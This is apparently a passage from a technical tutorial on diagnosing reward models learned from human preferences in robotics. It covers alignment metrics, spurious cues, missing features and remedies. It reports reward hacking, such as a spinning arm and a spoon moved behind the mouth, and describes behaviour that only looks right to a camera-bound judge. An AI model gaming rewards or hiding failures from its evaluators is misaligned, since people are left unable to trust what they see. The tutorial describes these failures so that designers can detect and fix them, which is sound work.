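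The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* needs only comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues compute it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs with equal returns for which the person has a preference, and Y₀ counts the pairs that only the person calls a tie. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The careful person's preferences therefore give a coefficient of 1 for the careful weighting, 0.33 for the balanced one and −0.33 for the hurried one. If the person calls the middle and wide paths equal, even the careful weighting scores only 0.82, because it gives the two paths different returns.

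To test whether the coefficient helps people write rewards, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander. A domain expert had compared 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs with the expert's answers. Each time they changed the weights, all the participants saw the new return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and tested them in 125 landings.

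Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other group (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient also reported a significantly lower mental workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average. The samples are tiny, with only five people in the group without the coefficient. That group's mean of 20 percent and standard error of 20 points would result if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four failed completely.

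Muslimani and colleagues propose replacing cross-entropy with a new loss, a smooth version of this coefficient. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they used comparisons that favoured faster laps to learn the weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, because some comparisons that the model couldn't fit kept lowering it, while the new loss gave 7.0. Lap times averaged 278 seconds with cross-entropy and 271 seconds with the new loss.

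High agreement on stored pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. For a reaching arm and the one-legged Hopper, researchers trained reward models on thousands of comparisons derived from each person's ratings. With the new loss, the policies had average returns of −23 on the arm and 1,011 on Hopper, compared with −3.5 and 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward.

### Watching the robot in new surroundings

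The remaining check is to plan or train with the reward and watch what the robot does. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can look bad in this test if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a bad reward can look good if it happens to favour the right behaviour in the test surroundings. Suppose the person ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and the program learns the order A, C, B. The robot goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot chooses C, the worst outcome, over B.

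The test should therefore include surroundings that rule out the robot's usual solution. In the cup task, the designer could move the laptop, add a second one, or block the middle path. The Fetch arm had learned a reward whose flaw did no harm in the training scene, but in a new scene the arm never reached for its goal.

To tell whether a failure comes from a bad reward or bad optimisation, the designer can record a demonstration in the new surroundings and compare its predicted return with that of the robot's behaviour. Suppose people prefer the demonstration. If the reward model also gives the demonstration a higher return, the planner or training has failed to find behaviour that scores well under the reward. If the reward model gives the robot's behaviour a higher return, the reward is wrong.

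People should judge the clips without knowing which reward or version produced them. Twenty comparisons can be enough to detect a clear improvement. If there were no difference, people would prefer the new behaviour in 15 or more of the 20 only about 2 percent of the time.

### When accurate ranking gives a weak signal

A policy in training needs to know which actions helped, and a model can rank whole attempts correctly without providing that information. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, tested this with models that watch a robot and predict its progress on a task, from 0 to 1. The policy earns the ordinary reward for success plus

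γp′ − p

where p and p′ are the predicted progress before and after an action. This is potential shaping, which can make learning much faster or slower.

A common way to train such a model is to label each moment of a successful attempt with the fraction of time that has passed. A model trained this way may predict rising progress even when an attempt is failing. Suppose predicted progress is 0.60 just before the arm drops the cup and 0.62 just after. Ignoring the discount, the policy receives a reward of 0.02 for dropping it. A model that detected the drop might instead predict 0.20 afterwards, giving the policy a reward of -0.40.

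Nie and colleagues started from one model trained on time labels and continued its training in several ways. One version also learned to pick the successful attempt from pairs of successful and failed attempts. Another learned relations within an attempt, such as that progress is lower after a drop than before it. Both versions used the same extra recordings. The researchers then froze the models and used them to train policies on four simulated manipulation tasks, with five runs per task. The average success column shows the paper's main measure, the success rate averaged over all of training.

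| Continued training | Correct order after a loss (%) | Range of predictions | Average success (%) | Final success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 42 | 0.593 | 19.6 | 46.1 |
| Time labels and ranked attempts | 49 | 0.568 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
| Relations only | 59 | 0.002 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| Time labels and relations | 54 | 0.510 | 36.7 | 74.7 |

The model in the second row picked the successful attempt in 95 percent of held-out pairs, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98 percent on the four tasks used for policy training. Yet policies trained with its reward learned no faster than those in the first row. The 95 percent comes from an output that compared whole attempts, while the 19.4 percent comes from a separate output of the same network, which predicted the progress that set the reward. The experiment therefore shows that learning to rank attempts didn't improve the step-by-step predictions.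 It doesn't show that a single reward function was both accurate and useless.

The model in the third row failed differently. It ordered the moments before and after a loss correctly more often than any other model, but all its predictions lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the shaping reward was tiny compared with the reward of 1 for success. Accuracy and EPIC do not depend on scale, so neither would reveal this problem. The time labels from successful attempts fixed the scale, which is one reason to keep such recordings in the training data.

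A designer can check for both problems by plotting the predictions over a recording in which the robot makes an obvious mistake. The curve should fall at the mistake by much more than it ordinarily varies. If the curve doesn't fall, people can correct the reward by marking the mistakes. In the real-robot tests, marking the events in five imperfect attempts took about a minute per task. After 30 minutes of training on precise insertion tasks, policies succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent with Robometer, the ready-made reward model by Liang and colleagues.

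### Spurious cues

A reward model may rely on a property that was common in the preferred clips but wasn't the reason they were preferred. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They made trajectories of varying quality by adding different amounts of noise to a good policy. A program then labelled 52,326 pairs of them using the true reward. The model's input contained everything needed to compute the true reward. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one, averaged over three runs.

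| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs (%) | 96.6 | 97.6 | 92.8 |
| Success with learned reward (%) | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| Success with true reward (%) | 83 | 99 | 97 |
| Predicted return, policy from learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return, policy from true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The learned reward gave the worse policy a higher return in every task, so the training algorithm had done its job.

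In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. If the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, moving it to 5 cm improves both measures. But if the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the signed difference is −10, so the reward is higher there than at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

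The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also rewarded the speed of one joint. Suppose that speed has a weight of 0.1 and stays between −1 and 1 in the recordings. It then changes the reward in the recordings by at most 0.1, which hardly affects any comparison, but at a speed of 50 it adds 5.

When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds, which the true reward didn't use, performance on the reaching task improved greatly, but test accuracy rose only slightly. Across their experiments, test accuracy wasn't strongly related to performance, and some models with over 99 percent accuracy still produced poor policies.

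A designer can look for such cues by changing one property at a time, such as the colour of the cup or the speed of a joint, and checking whether the predicted return changes when it shouldn't. For a neural network, the slope of the reward with respect to each input gives similar information. In the reaching task, these slopes showed that the reward increased as the arm moved away from the target along one axis.

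The policy can also learn a misleading cue independently of the reward model. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites agents in the game CoinRun that trained with the coin always on the right and confused running right with getting the coin. If the reward model gives the bad behaviour a low return, the policy is at fault and more comparisons won't help.

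### Adding reasons to the answers

In their work on reason-augmented feedback, Hwang and colleagues use the reason for a choice to rule out spurious cues. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the reason into a direction ψ in the same space. The program splits φ into a part along the reason,

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and a remainder. It trains the reward from the first part to predict the choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the reward from the remainder. In the earlier example of the toy box, the difference in size then has to explain the choice, and the penalty discourages the model from using colour.

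The main test had four tasks in which a robot arm had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick or pull and always blue when it was to push or place. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows the percentage of trajectory pairs that the reward models still ranked correctly from camera images.

| Training data | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
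|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, choices only | 17 | 61 | 46 | 5 |
| Four tasks, choices only | 53 | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| Four tasks, choices and reasons | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Before the swap, the single-task models were 83 to 100 percent accurate. A score of 5 percent means the model almost always preferred the wrong cube.

The second row supports using more varied pairs. Across the four tasks, neither colour always marks the larger cube, and accuracy rises even without reasons. Four tasks also provide more answers, but in a separate test with two tasks, extra answers of the same kind barely helped the methods that didn't use reasons in this way.

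Reasons helped less when the models received object positions instead of images. Adding reasons raised accuracy on picking from 71 to 77 percent with four tasks, but lowered it on pulling from 91 to 86. The designer doesn't need to give a reason for every answer. With two tasks, accuracy on picking was 78 percent when a quarter of the pairs had reasons, 82 percent when every pair had one, and 54 percent for a single-task model without reasons.

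A program generated all the choices and reasons, and every test took place in simulation. Real people may leave out the property that mattered or give a reason they thought of after choosing.

### Exploited errors

A planner searches for trajectories that the reward model scores highly, and a score can be high because the trajectory is good or because the model overrates it. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find overrated trajectories.

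Suppose one in a thousand possible trajectories is bad but has a higher predicted return than any good one. A planner that samples 10 trajectories at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a trajectory. The chance rises to 12 percent with 128 samples and nearly 100 percent with 10,000. A test of 200 random trajectories would miss the problem 82 percent of the time.

At first, more optimisation usually improves the behaviour, because the reward is roughly right about familiar trajectories. The behaviour starts to get worse when the remaining gains in predicted return come mostly from errors in the reward. This happened on a tiny scale in the second round of the cup search. The spinning arm is a serious case, because its predicted return was 13 times that of the good policy, while its true return was −42.7 compared with the good policy's −5.6. In the Atari experiments with frozen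 reward models, the predicted return also rose while the score collapsed.

Outside a benchmark, the designer can't plot the true return, but can plot the predicted return next to an independent measure, such as the number of cups delivered without a spill or the share of people who prefer this week's clips to last week's. If the predicted return rises while the other measure falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the learned reward. An unusually high predicted return is also a warning sign, but the size of the excess is a poor guide to how badly the policy fails. In the scratching task, the bad policy succeeded only 1 percent of the time, although its predicted return was 1.6 times the good policy's.

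Fresh comparisons on current behaviour are the best-supported remedy, with evidence from the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues and of Ibarz and colleagues. Tien and colleagues also recommend asking for feedback repeatedly during training and covering a wider range of behaviour. The new pairs should include the exploit next to an ordinary good attempt, because comparing two clips of a spinning arm would only show which spin is less bad.

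Until those answers arrive, the designer can limit the optimisation by searching less, stopping training earlier, penalising uncertainty or keeping the robot close to demonstrated behaviour. These limits reduce the damage but don't correct the reward, and they prevent the robot from finding behaviour better than the demonstrations. If the robot's attempts have become too strange for people to compare usefully, a new demonstration gives the comparisons a sensible starting point.

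### Missing features

Suppose the person cares whether the cup tilts, but the reward has no feature for tilt. Two clips of the middle path, one with the cup level and one with it tilted, have identical features, so the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The person chooses the level cup every time. If half of all pairs are like this, even a model that predicts the rest perfectly can't exceed 75 percent accuracy, however many answers it receives.

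Low accuracy on the training pairs is therefore one symptom of a missing feature, if the person answers repeated questions consistently. If their answers vary, noise is a more likely cause. The designer should look at the pairs where the model was confident and wrong, or where it predicted a tie but the person clearly preferred one trajectory, and ask the person to explain their choice. An answer such as "the coffee nearly spilled" identifies the missing feature.

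But the program can also use a listed feature to account for the effect of a missing one. If the arm tilts the cup more on wide paths, the program can explain the person's dislike of tilting by lowering the weight on clearance. Accuracy stays high until someone fits a better gripper that keeps the cup level. The robot then passes too close to the laptop, even though a wider path would no longer tilt the cup. Tien and colleagues found that hiding properties the true reward depends on can also make their policies worse.

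It is safer to add the one property that people mention than to add every available measurement, because irrelevant inputs caused the spinning arm. The next step is to collect pairs in which that property varies while the others stay roughly the same, since more answers about the old features won't help.

### A new layout

A reward can have all the right features and still fail when the surroundings change, because people's earlier answers may not determine the reward in the new setting. Before the robot acts, the designer can test for this by generating trajectories for the new layout with a simulator or dynamics model, then scoring them with several reward models trained on different samples of the answers. If the models disagree about which of two trajectories is better, the earlier answers don't determine the ranking, and that pair is worth showing to people for comparison.

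Models that agree may still share an error, so people should also watch the robot carry out a few plans in a safe version of the scene. A demonstration in the new layout is useful when none of the robot's own plans is acceptable. More varied training scenes may prevent the problem, and the best evidence for this is the experiment with the coloured cubes.

### Behaviour that only looks right

People who judge clips reward what they can see. Suppose the arm has to grip a cup, and a single camera films it from two metres in front. If the gripper closes 20 cm in front of the cup, it looks only about 11 percent larger than it would at the cup, and it hides the gap. A person could easily mistake this for a successful grip.

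None of the tests based on these clips would reveal the error. Held-out accuracy and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would both be high, because the reward model predicts exactly what people say. New comparisons from the same camera would make the problem worse by rewarding the trick again. Optimisation also makes such cases more common, since the policy repeats whatever earns approval, including positions that hide a failure.

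The designer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same camera. A second view from the side, a force sensor in the gripper, or a person in the room who checks whether the cup has moved would reveal the gap. If this evidence conflicts with the answers, people should judge the affected clips again with the better view, and the program should refit the reward without the old answers. Making the robot transparent, as Katkuri and colleagues did in simulation, isn't possible on a real desk.

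### Matching symptoms to remedies

Several of these failures look alike at first, so it makes sense to run the test before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the reward model both prefer a demonstration to the robot's behaviour | Weak planner or policy training | Compare the predicted returns of both | Search or train for longer, and leave the reward alone |
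| The model ranks attempts well, but the policy learns slowly | Step rewards are wrong or too small | Plot predictions over an attempt with a known mistake | Mark mistakes within attempts, and keep successful recordings |
| Accuracy is high, but behaviour fails when an irrelevant property changes | Spurious cue | Change one property at a time | More varied pairs, reasons, or fewer irrelevant inputs |
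| Predicted return rises while people's approval falls | Exploited error | Compare recent clips with older ones | Fresh comparisons, with a limit on the planner until they arrive |
| Accuracy stays low although the person is consistent | Missing feature | Ask about pairs with similar features | Add the feature and vary it |
| The robot succeeds in the old layout and fails in a new one | Old answers leave the reward open | Score new trajectories with several reward models | Comparisons or a demonstration in the new layout |
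| People approve the clips, but the task isn't done | The camera hides the failure | Use a second view or a sensor | Judge the clips again with better evidence |
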